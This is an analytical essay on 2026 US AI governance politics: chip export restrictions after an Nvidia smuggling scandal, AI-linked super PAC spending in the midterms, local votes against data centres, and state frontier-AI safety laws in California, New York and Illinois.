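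The June date is from Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), and most of the November dates are from Lau and colleagues. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's text was still the one from its Armed Services Committee.

Tim Scott, the Republican committee chair who had not yet consented, did so shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. As of 4 December, however, Congress had not published the final text, neither chamber had voted on it and the president had not signed it. Eastland's account of the agreement relies on unnamed sources. A veto looked unlikely. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, pointed out in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026)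 that Trump wanted the bill's defence spending and its money for the war in Iran.

### The remote-access rule

The administration limited Chinese companies' remote use of American chips without waiting for Congress. That summer, White House adviser Michael Kratsios had said that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

The November rule makes exporters responsible for what happens in a foreign data centre. Before shipping advanced chips, an exporter has to get information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data centre doesn't provide it, the law presumes the exporter knew a licence was necessary. Linked sites count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading chips across several buildings. According to Holland & Knight, an exporter may also need a licence if a non-Chinese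 customer of the data centre trains a model for a Chinese company.

The scandal may have affected the rule's timing but probably had little effect on its content. Such a detailed rule would be hard to write in the 18 days after the first Times report. The Standard also notes that Nvidia had warned in July that a proposal of this kind could have "a material impact on our business". The Treasury and the National Security Council directed BIS to issue the rule, so part of the administration had apparently decided to act before the scandal became public.

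In 2026 Nvidia still had the president's sympathy but, unlike in 2025, it could not rely on the whole administration. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reportedly led criticism within the Cabinet of how the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, enforced the chip controls, according to The Business Times.

### What differed from the year before

Several things changed at once, and each explains part of the result:

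| What changed | What it could explain | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Scandal | Why party leaders turned against Nvidia so quickly | Why the Senate text had chip language in July |
| Elections | Why Republicans might want to settle their own terms before January | Why chip bills moved ahead of domestic AI rules |
| Coalition | Why no single leader blocked the bills | Whether the coalition caused the shift or resulted from it |
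| Advocates' capacity | Why detailed bills were ready | Why the GAIN AI Act, also ready, failed |
| Nvidia's credibility | Why its arguments about Huawei and tracking persuaded fewer people | Why some Republicans already distrusted it in 2025 |
| Nvidia's stake in China | Why it began to accept limits | Why it was still lobbying in September |

In 2025, when Congress dropped chip limits, their supporters included Microsoft and Amazon. The 2026 bills gave cloud companies no priority in buying chips and could even hurt Microsoft and OpenAI, which were trying to build data centres abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Chip limits therefore did better when they offered large companies less. This is evidence against the idea that controls succeed only when powerful companies want them, though it is consistent with the idea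 that they need powerful officials.

Chip limits had more support in Congress in November 2026. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions, and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, called new limits highly probable. IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling'* reports that Scott threatened to subpoena Commerce Secretary Lutnick after he withdrew from a hearing, and that the White House said about an hour later that Lutnick would testify. Kennedy supported the subpoena, but he had already doubted Huang a year earlier, so the scandal seems to have had more effect on Republicans who had stayed quiet.

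The effects of the scandal and the elections are hard to separate because the two were only five days apart. Leaders put chip export limits into the defence bill but left most AI regulation for the next Congress. A general fear of voters angry about AI should have helped domestic safety rules too, so this suggests that the scandal, or at least concern about China, mattered more. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Republicans still controlled the negotiations and domestic rules had less support among them. Comparing Republicans who were about to leave Congress with those who had to worry about re-election could help.

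Nvidia also had less to lose. It told investors not to expect any revenue from China, and its sales to Chinese data centres were close to zero. On 30 November it endorsed legislation to give the remote-access rule a clearer legal basis. The rule was already in force by then, so Nvidia gave up much less by supporting the legislation than it would have in July.

Huang's testimony further damaged Nvidia's best arguments. He told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he also endorsed the principle behind the GAIN AI Act, that America should get the most advanced chips first.

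### Policy windows

Political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) offers a way to combine these explanations. It describes three processes that run mostly separately: officials come to regard some condition as a problem, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years, and elections and changes in public mood affect what politicians are willing to support. A policy window opens when all three coincide. It usually closes quickly, so somebody has to be ready to connect a proposal to the problem.

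Some chances to change policy come on schedule. The defence bill provides one every year, which is why sponsors keep trying to attach measures to it. Other chances depend on an accident or a scandal. In late 2026, both kinds came at the same time.

New limits need both a prepared bill and an event that makes opposing it embarrassing. The GAIN AI Act had a complete text, a determined sponsor and a place in the Senate's bill, but no such event had happened. When officials learned of the flaw in Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, they had no procedure for restricting an unsafe model and had to improvise with export controls. The chip bills, by contrast, had already been through months of revision when the Megaspeed story broke, and their sponsors then had only about five weeks until the December agreement.

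Kingdon's account can't be used to predict which events will open a policy window, however. The Justice Department announced in December 2025 that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export $160 million of Nvidia chips to China. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to sell billions of dollars' worth of servers to Chinese buyers. These cases were direct evidence that people were evading the controls, yet neither produced a new law. Unlike those cases, the Megaspeed affair discredited the person who had persuaded the president to loosen the rules. That difference is easy to see in hindsight, but Kingdon's account explains little if we judge whether a window was open by whether a proposal succeeded.

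Chris McGuire, who had worked on the 2022 controls, wanted Congress to vote on the three bills separately to show that it was serious. Attaching them to the defence bill made a veto less likely, but it also meant that no member had to take a recorded position on chips alone, so researchers will not be able to count how many legislators wanted each bill.

### What safety groups added

Safety groups were active in 2026, but most of their publicly known activity came after the scandal. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation joined 14 other security and AI policy figures in asking the Justice Department to investigate Nvidia's response to smuggling, according to HeadTopics' *Congress moves to scrutinize Nvidia, AI safety after midterms shift Washington mood*. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had recently co-founded a group that wants stronger AI rules and export limits, spoke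 sharply to reporters about ending the policy. Hawks would have made the same demands without the safety groups.

The advocates may not have known how the negotiations were going. In November, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI expected at least three bills to be added to the defence package and become law. On 3 December, the day Scott agreed, Marketplace quoted Steinhauser as giving at most a 65% chance that a couple of the measures would pass. He may have been cautious, but a group that had helped settle the final terms would probably have been more confident.

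Safety researchers' best claim to influence concerns the technical content of the Chip Security Act. Hawks wanted to stop smuggling, but they still needed a way to track chips. In 2024, the year before the act's first version, Sastry and colleagues had suggested an international registry of AI chips so that regulators would know where large amounts of computing power are. If the bill's drafters drew on this kind of research, safety researchers gave the hawks a method that they might not have developed as soon. The researchers deserve much less credit if the drafters borrowed their approach from existing export audits or from a chip company's engineers.

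Safety groups could also have helped to keep Democrats and Republicans behind the same bill. Their staff come from both parties, and a Democrat worried about runaway AI development could support a bill that a Republican valued for its effect on China. But Warren and Banks were already working together, and opposition to China is popular in both parties, so it would be hard to tell whether safety groups made a difference. The MATCH Act seems even less dependent on them, because restricting chipmaking machines had been government policy since 2018.

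Documents from before 29 October would show whether the groups did more. The most useful would be successive drafts of the Chip Security Act and the memos that committee staff received between drafts.

Co-sponsor records are easier to get because Congress publishes the date each member joined a bill. Researchers could match those dates with the groups' meetings and compare members the groups visited with similar members they did not. If the visited members signed on earlier and had not previously taken a hard line on China, the groups probably recruited them. If most co-sponsors joined in November, the scandal is a better explanation.

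If Nvidia's records include its lobbying plans from 2025, they may also show whether the company really thought safety advocates were behind the GAIN AI Act or was only using a label it hoped Republicans would dislike. Scott told Huang at the hearing that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all documents related to the affair, however remotely.

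## Whether voters and local protest change decisions on chips and data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans elected a new Congress, and in dozens of towns they also voted on whether to allow data centres. These votes are the best test so far of the claim that policy depends on how many people support each side. Groups on opposite sides of the AI debate spent well over $100 million on the congressional races, so the elections also show how much campaign spending can achieve when voters are paying attention.

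Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They would probably have done well even if nobody had mentioned AI, because President Trump was unpopular for many other reasons. It is therefore hard to tell how much the issue of AI affected the result.

### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, wants light national rules for AI. Its best-known backers are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes its model, which came from a cryptocurrency super PAC called Fairshake. The organisers raise a very large fund, spend it against candidates who want strict rules, and support friendly candidates in both parties.

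Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, started Public First a few months later to oppose it. Public First wants stricter rules for AI developers. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), Public First consists of a non-profit, Public First Action, and three super PACs, one supporting Republicans, one supporting Democrats and one supporting both.

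The table combines the networks' own fundraising claims with post-election figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The $125 million figure comes from Exame's *Anthropic, do Claude, dobra aporte eleitoral para US$ 40 milhões* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million by July 2026 | over $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
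| Spent on the midterms | at least $54 million | over $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |

The side that wants more regulation apparently spent more, although that summer Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* had described safety groups as far behind in fundraising. Leading the Future spent less than half of what it had raised and plans to keep spending in the 2028 campaign.

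Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. According to Anthropic (2026), the group may use both gifts only for public education and policy work, not to influence the election of any candidate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to one of the super PACs, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave that super PAC more than $2 million.

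The restriction on Anthropic's gifts probably matters less than it seems, because Anthropic's money can pay for Public First Action's policy work and free other donors' money for elections. Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC between April and June. That money could all have come from other donors, but the group does not disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot check how it divides the money.

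Neither network campaigned mainly on chips. Their main dispute was whether a single national system should override state AI laws, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift, it did list export controls on AI chips among the policies Public First Action would support. But a candidate who won with the group's help may have had no position on exports.

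### The fight over a Manhattan seat

The networks' most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's AI law, was a candidate. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that pro-safety groups spent $19 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. About $15 million of the pro-safety money came from Public First.

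Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote and no significant AI money. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He then promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores.

The candidate Leading the Future opposed lost, but Lasher, the Democratic nominee, also wanted the regulation the group had tried to prevent. It is also hard to show that the group's money decided the race, because Lasher was already the favourite and had the help of $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. Public First, which backed the losing candidate, outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one.

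Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted legislators to know that it would target anyone who led a push for AI rules without the industry's input, and Public First wanted them to know that it would support those who did. If the threat worked, fewer state legislators should have sponsored AI bills after June. In that case, an $8 million campaign in one district could affect policy across the country, even though Lasher agrees with Bores.

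Leading the Future also lost some support because of the victory. Brockman, who had already given $25 million, withdrew a planned second gift of the same size after OpenAI employees strongly objected, according to NDTV Profit. The cancelled gift was three times what the network had spent against Bores. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, later said he would not give again. Meanwhile, Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June and attributed the increase to anger at industry spending.

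Brockman's withdrawal is some of the best evidence in this campaign that AI workers have power. The employees had no vote on the gift, but a company president who needs scarce researchers has reason to care what they think. He may also have wanted to avoid bad publicity, and his messages from those weeks would help show why he withdrew.

By the time of the New York primary, AI groups had spent more than $50 million on 35 elections, and Rogelberg concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return.

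### Why a high win rate proves little

At least 85% of Leading the Future's congressional candidates won in the November elections, compared with 59% of Public First's. The difference mostly reflects which candidates each network chose. Leading the Future spread its money widely and backed many candidates in safe seats.

Fairshake's results show how much this choice can matter. Its spokesman claimed victory in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) uses slightly different totals and separates the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's money went to losing campaigns.

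A group's influence on a race is its candidate's chance of winning with the group's money minus the chance without it. A win rate measures only the chance with the money, averaged over all the races. Suppose one group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning with or without its money. It can expect 38 winners and a 95% win rate, but it has added nobody to Congress. Another group backs 10 candidates and raises each one's chance from 40% to 55%. Its expected win rate is only 55%, but its money adds 1.5 members on average.

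Primaries are a better place to look for influence, because in a safe seat the primary usually decides who goes to Congress. Both networks spent mostly on primaries, a total of $50.7 million. Sledge found that by late October they had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI was.

Committees linked to Leading the Future did enter one Senate race late, spending $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Graham lost, although Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024. The side that crypto and AI groups supported lost nine of the 12 competitive races with results by the morning after the election, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).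 These losses do not show that the money was useless or harmful, because several of the losers were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats and might have lost by more without it.

Even a winning candidate may not do what a donor wants. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main beneficiaries of its spending, called for federal "guardrails".

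Many voters would not have known that AI money was involved. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI and crypto groups' advertisements in Illinois only occasionally mentioned their industries, and mostly promised to oppose Trump and support liberal policies. Exame describes similar advertisements elsewhere about public safety and the cost of living. So a candidate's victory with this help doesn't show that voters agreed with the donor about AI.

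Leading the Future may not need many victories because, as its spokesman pointed out, AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Even if all 56 Democratic senators supported a bill, it would need at least four Republicans. Baumgartner and colleagues found that, in lobbying generally, whoever defends the current law starts well ahead.

### What voters told exit pollsters

*Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Other accounts of the same result, including The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, say the question covered AI and data centres together. If so, a voter who fears losing a job to AI could have rated the issue as important without caring about data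 centres.

With either wording, the poll cannot show how many votes the issue changed. A lifelong Democrat might truthfully call data centres crucial, yet have voted for the same candidate if nobody had proposed any. Someone who wanted more data centres could also call them crucial. And people may call a subject important when a pollster asks about it directly, even if they would not have mentioned it themselves.

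Other polls suggest that few voters put AI or data centres first. In an NBC poll in October, only 3% named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. Blue Rose Research had earlier asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, and AI ranked 29th, though it had risen more than any other. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that in its exit poll, data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue.

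*It was a data center election after all* (2026), from Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, argues that the 3% is misleading. It says that almost nobody would have chosen data centres in 2024, and that voters angry about them because of electricity prices may have told NBC that their main concern was the cost of living. This is plausible, but the same argument could be used to treat almost any local grievance as part of a national one.

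Some evidence also goes against the idea that data centres won seats for Democrats. Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason argues that this was because many Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the issue no longer separated the candidates. Another possibility is that Democrats in difficult races were more willing to try the subject.

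In a survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican, according to *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article by the survey's researchers in Talking Points Memo. The link between opposing data centres and planning to vote Democratic remained after the researchers took party, ideology and demographics into account. But people often adopt their favourite candidates' opinions, so opposition to data centres may have been partly a result of supporting Democrats.

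If Reason is right that both parties moved, the election results won't show the full effect of public opinion. Candidates changed their positions before anyone voted, as politicians do when they expect voters to notice. This is the best argument that voters had influence in 2026, but it applies much better to data centres than to chip exports, since neither exit poll, as reported, asked about exports. Congressional leaders did agree to chip limits a month after the election, but they were also facing the Nvidia scandal.

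### Forty-one local votes

On the same day, voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, more than half of them in Ohio. They approved all but one, according to The Free Press Journal. Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a measure for extra review of industrial projects. Other counts differ slightly. Reason reports two defeats for opponents of data centres, and NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions.

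Opponents of data centres won these votes much more consistently than either spending network won seats. The question was also much clearer than in a congressional race, because people were voting only on data centres. As Culpepper would expect, business lost when the public was paying close attention and voters made the decision.

However, the measures varied widely, so counting them all as bans would exaggerate what voters had decided. Some banned data centres outright or imposed a moratorium (a temporary halt). Others limited energy use or required voters to approve a project before construction. A few were advisory and only urged officials to act.

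Even real bans affect computing power only where somebody wanted to build. A town with no proposed data centre loses nothing by banning them, while a county that refuses one very large project may remove more capacity than dozens of such towns. Analysts in The Free Press Journal also warned that developers might move to other states. Counting ballot measures therefore doesn't show how much capacity is delayed or never built anywhere.

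### The Texas pause

A halt to new data-centre permits in Texas could matter more than all 41 local votes. The state accounts for roughly a quarter of the data-centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030, according to a GLJ Research estimate in The Free Press Journal. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, said in 2025 that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026, as opposition grew, he announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres.

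After the announcement, the campaign group Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some permits, and the state then shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said he had paused permits "in name only" and promised a moratorium on construction. She won the election. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms also won the governorship after campaigning partly on a moratorium.

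Abbott's reversal is difficult to explain if companies and states make the decisions about data centres. Texas had a lot of investment to lose, so Lindblom's theory of structural power predicts that its governor would protect data centres. No rival industry or national-security agency appears to have demanded the pause. Abbott faced an election, and voters had turned against the projects.

Later events fit Lindblom's theory better. The governor made voters a public promise, but the state kept approving some projects until a campaign group examined the permits. Public attention forced the announcement but did not by itself ensure that the state followed through. Hinojosa's moratorium will be a stronger test, because she will have to consider the lost investment herself once she is in office.

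### What opponents object to

The August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage, including water use, came up in 28% of answers, and harm to quality of life, such as noise, in 15%. Distrust of AI or its industry came up in 13%, and utility bills in 10%. Critics also say data centres create too few jobs to justify state incentives.

The 13% category also includes people who simply dislike technology companies, so fear of an AI catastrophe must account for less than that. But one respondent came close to the safety advocates' position, wanting AI to be "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment".

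These answers may understate how much attitudes to AI contribute. CBS News found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to oppose a local data centre, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. A resident who attends a planning meeting out of a general dislike of AI may talk about water because the council can do something about it. But people could also come to dislike AI after a data centre disturbs their town.

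Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represented people's fears of being replaced by AI, losing their livelihoods and paying more for energy. That describes a broad protest fairly, although his organisation benefits if politicians interpret the protest as support for AI safety.

### Does slower building count as compute governance?

Compute governance aims to influence how AI is developed, but residents who ban a noisy data centre usually have other aims. The ban may still slow AI, just as a fuel tax introduced to raise money may reduce pollution. Only that effect matters for safety, but the residents' aim matters when judging safety advocates' influence, because advocates cannot take credit for a restriction that residents wanted for other reasons.

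The size of the effect depends on how fast computing capacity is growing. If capacity doubles every T months and restrictions remove a share s of it, the country reaches the original level late by

T × log₂(1 / (1 − s))

Suppose restrictions remove 25% of capacity, about as much as losing all the planned capacity in Texas and replacing none of it. Making up the loss would take 0.415 of a doubling, which is about five months if capacity doubles every year, two and a half months if it doubles every six months, and ten months if it doubles every two years. These estimates are on the high side, because developers would build some of the missing capacity elsewhere. But if a restriction permanently slowed growth, the delay would keep getting longer.

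A five-month delay could be valuable to someone who expects dangerous systems within a few years and has a plan for the extra time. But a local moratorium applies equally to a data centre for hospital records and one for training the most powerful models. A company short of computing capacity can also keep training its own models by renting less to customers. Universities and small developers, which rent most of the capacity they use, might be the first to lose access.

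Local bans also give officials no information about what companies are training. An energy limit is closer to compute governance than a ban, because a site's power supply limits how many chips it can run, but a company can split a training run between sites. A rule that allowed construction but required operators to report very large training runs would slow AI less but help a government supervise it much more.

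Restrictions could also send data centres abroad, where American officials would have less control over them. Days after the election, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build overseas. If he does, fewer data centres would move abroad, though his aim would be to protect investment.

### Whether safety groups should join the protests

Opposition to data centres is attractive to safety groups mainly because so many people share it. In the August survey, 65% of Americans and 52% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. Few other AI policies give ordinary people such a visible target or such an easy way to act. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told reporters that members of Congress would now fear going against voters more than they feared pro-AI spending. Safety groups could use that fear to win their votes for rules on testing or disclosure.

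A coalition with residents has the same weakness as one with China hawks, because the partner may get what it wants before safety groups do. A company can offer to pay for its own power plant, use less water and build farther from homes. Many residents would then have little reason to keep opposing the project. Safety groups would have helped to improve it, but AI would be no safer because the data centre would still train the same models.

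AI safety advocates who join protests against data centres could also lose allies. Anthropic needs large amounts of compute, and it describes its support for Public First Action as a way to keep America ahead in AI. China hawks want chips in American data centres rather than Chinese ones. Both would find it harder to work with a group trying to block those data centres. A group such as PauseAI, which already wants to halt the largest training runs, would lose much less by joining.

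The choice probably depends on what a safety group wants next. If it wants Congress to tighten chip export controls, it needs the hawks, and a campaign against American data centres would divert money and effort from that goal. If it wants limits on domestic training, it has few powerful allies, and angry residents may be its best chance of getting a hearing. It could also support residents' demands that data centres disclose their power use and tenants, without asking for a ban. Disclosure would help residents, and also regulators who want to find large clusters.

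### Separating voters from donors

The new Congress will make better evidence possible. Researchers could compare members' votes on AI bills with how strongly their districts oppose data centres and how much money they received from each network. If voters' views determine these votes, members from districts with strong opposition should support restrictions even when Leading the Future helped to elect them. If funding determines them, members from districts with similar levels of opposition should vote differently depending on who funded them.

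The comparison needs a record of each member's views before the spending began, because both networks choose candidates who already seem friendly. Some members also have more than one interest group backing them. Public First's committees backed Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, according to CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, while Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent. Ricketts sits on the Banking Committee, whose chair had to agree to the chip bills. Without knowing what he thought about chips before the campaign, nobody could attribute his vote to either group.

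Survey experiments could measure how much a candidate's position on each issue affects votes, which the exit poll could not. Researchers would ask respondents to choose between two invented candidates whose positions on data centres, AI safety, chip exports and prices vary randomly. If a candidate's position on data centres changes many respondents' choices but their position on chip exports changes hardly any, politicians have little electoral reason to treat the protests as a demand for export controls.

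To study local decisions, researchers need to know each proposed project's capacity, when its developer first sought permission, and what happened to it, including whether it reopened elsewhere. Towns that passed restrictions are better compared with towns where a petition narrowly failed to reach the ballot. Researchers would learn little from a comparison with towns that rejected restrictions, because hardly any did. In Texas, permit records from before and after Abbott's announcement would show how much the pause reduced approvals and whether the largest projects were among the exceptions.

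## What happens when compute rules bind developers at home

Safety advocates were allied with China hawks in every major fight over chip exports, so those fights can't show what the advocates would achieve alone. Laws that impose costs on domestic AI companies are a better test. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's revoked order. The European Union has a law with a lower threshold. Advocates in these places did not rely on the argument that a rule would hold back foreign rivals, and opponents often argued that it would help those rivals.

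### California's two bills

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, ensure they could shut a model down, and submit to outside audits, according to the California Senate Rules Committee (2025). It would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The state attorney general could have held developers liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

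Wiener softened the bill that August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that anyone who spent less than $10 million on computation to fine-tune (further train) an existing model would have had no duties under the bill. This was a concession to people who work with open models, which anyone can download and modify. The industry still objected. In a coalition letter, CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, complained that the original developer would remain liable for harm from models that other people built from its model, which would make it too risky to release large models openly.

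OpenAI asked Wiener to leave the subject to the federal government. He replied that he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his bill but expected an "uphill fight" to pass one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because small specialised models might be just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions regardless of whether it was used in a risky setting. He then appointed a group of experts to advise on a replacement. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, also by Wiener.

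| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Financial trigger | Over $100 million to train a model, or $10 million to fine-tune one | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties |
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
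| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | A percentage of the model's computing cost | $1 million per violation |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Employees in certain safety roles |

The SB 1047 column draws partly on a comparison by the law firm ZwillGen. SB 1047 and SB 53 used the same number of operations as their threshold, so Newsom's doubts about using computation as a trigger can't have been decisive. The bills differed in how much they demanded of developers above that threshold. SB 53 makes large developers publish their own plans for managing catastrophic risks and fines them for breaking those plans, but it doesn't set a safety standard.

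The experts clearly influenced which subjects SB 53 covers. Their June 2025 report recommended openness about risks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and the sponsors' letter of support matched the bill to the report provision by provision. But the report did not determine how strong each provision would be. For instance, it recommended protecting contractors as well as employees, and early drafts did so. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, Wiener narrowed the protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", as San Francisco Public Press described in *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*.

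Other late changes also weakened the bill. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. A developer no longer had to report the theft of a model's weights unless the theft led to death or injury. The bill also no longer included outside audits, which would not have begun until 2030, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

AI companies had asked for at least some of this. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's three sponsoring organisations, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies had pressed Wiener's team about bad publicity and trade secrets. Gandhi also took those concerns seriously, so part of the concession may have come from the advocates themselves. Wiener's staff confirmed talks with TechNet, a trade group, and said Anthropic had given "technical assistance".

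Anthropic was the only major AI developer to publicly support SB 53. It also spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press (2026). Opposition was much smaller than it had been to SB 1047, which had 165 industry-side opponents. The Senate's analysis of SB 53 lists eight business groups against the bill and quotes a hostile letter from a ninth, Chamber of Progress. Nearly 50 organisations supported the bill, including labour unions, the children's group Common Sense Media and the state Democratic Party.

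### New York copies California

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes. It banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required a yearly outside audit and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Of 79 letters to legislators, 73 supported the bill, and a poll found 84% of New Yorkers in favour.

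Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated most of this out of the bill. A New York governor can wait until December to decide on a bill, then sign it on condition that legislators pass agreed changes in the new year. Several outlets, including Axios in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), reported that Hochul opened the bargaining by proposing to replace the whole text with California's. She signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026.

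Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions of the law. The later one drops the release ban, the audit and a special section on whistleblowers, and cuts the maximum fines by 90%. The sponsors did win some provisions that California's law lacks. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, repeat violations can cost $3 million, and large developers must file ownership details and pay towards the cost of supervision. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write rules, including new reporting duties, and that power could matter more than the fines. The law takes effect in January 2027.

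The 72-hour deadline is weaker than it appears, because the list of reportable incidents also came from California. The original bill would have required a report whenever somebody stole a model's weights, but the amended law requires one only if the theft causes death or injury. Gounardes, who had deliberately avoided that condition, told the San Francisco Public Press, "We could not get them to see our point of view on that."

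There is good evidence that companies wanted this outcome. OpenAI and the super PAC Leading the Future had lobbied Hochul to align the bill with SB 53. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $100,000 on online advertisements in the weeks before her deadline. Gounardes said the negotiators felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists. The investor Ron Conway and Julie Samuels, the president of the lobby group Tech:NYC, also helped Hochul raise money. Both sides had given her a reason to listen, since Bores also held a fundraiser for her that raised about $250,000.

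In *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, Lapowsky quotes a source who thought the super PAC had frightened Hochul. Her spokesperson replied that donations had no effect on her decisions. More usefully, Lapowsky reports that Hochul's draft went beyond what Tech:NYC had asked for. The lobby group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, so Hochul would probably have kept that wording if she had gone through the bill with local lobbyists clause by clause.

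It seems more likely that she wanted a single text that other states already used. President Trump was promising an executive order against conflicting state laws that week, and a law identical to California's would be harder to attack as part of a "patchwork". Tech:NYC (2025) praised the result in these terms. But OpenAI and Leading the Future had made the same argument to her, so they may still have influenced her.

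The bill's popularity did not protect its details. Culpepper's work on business power would predict this, since voters could see whether Hochul signed an AI safety law but were unlikely to follow how it defined an incident.

### Illinois puts the audit back

Illinois passed SB 315 in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law copies much of the text of California's law and adds a yearly independent audit. The vote was 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

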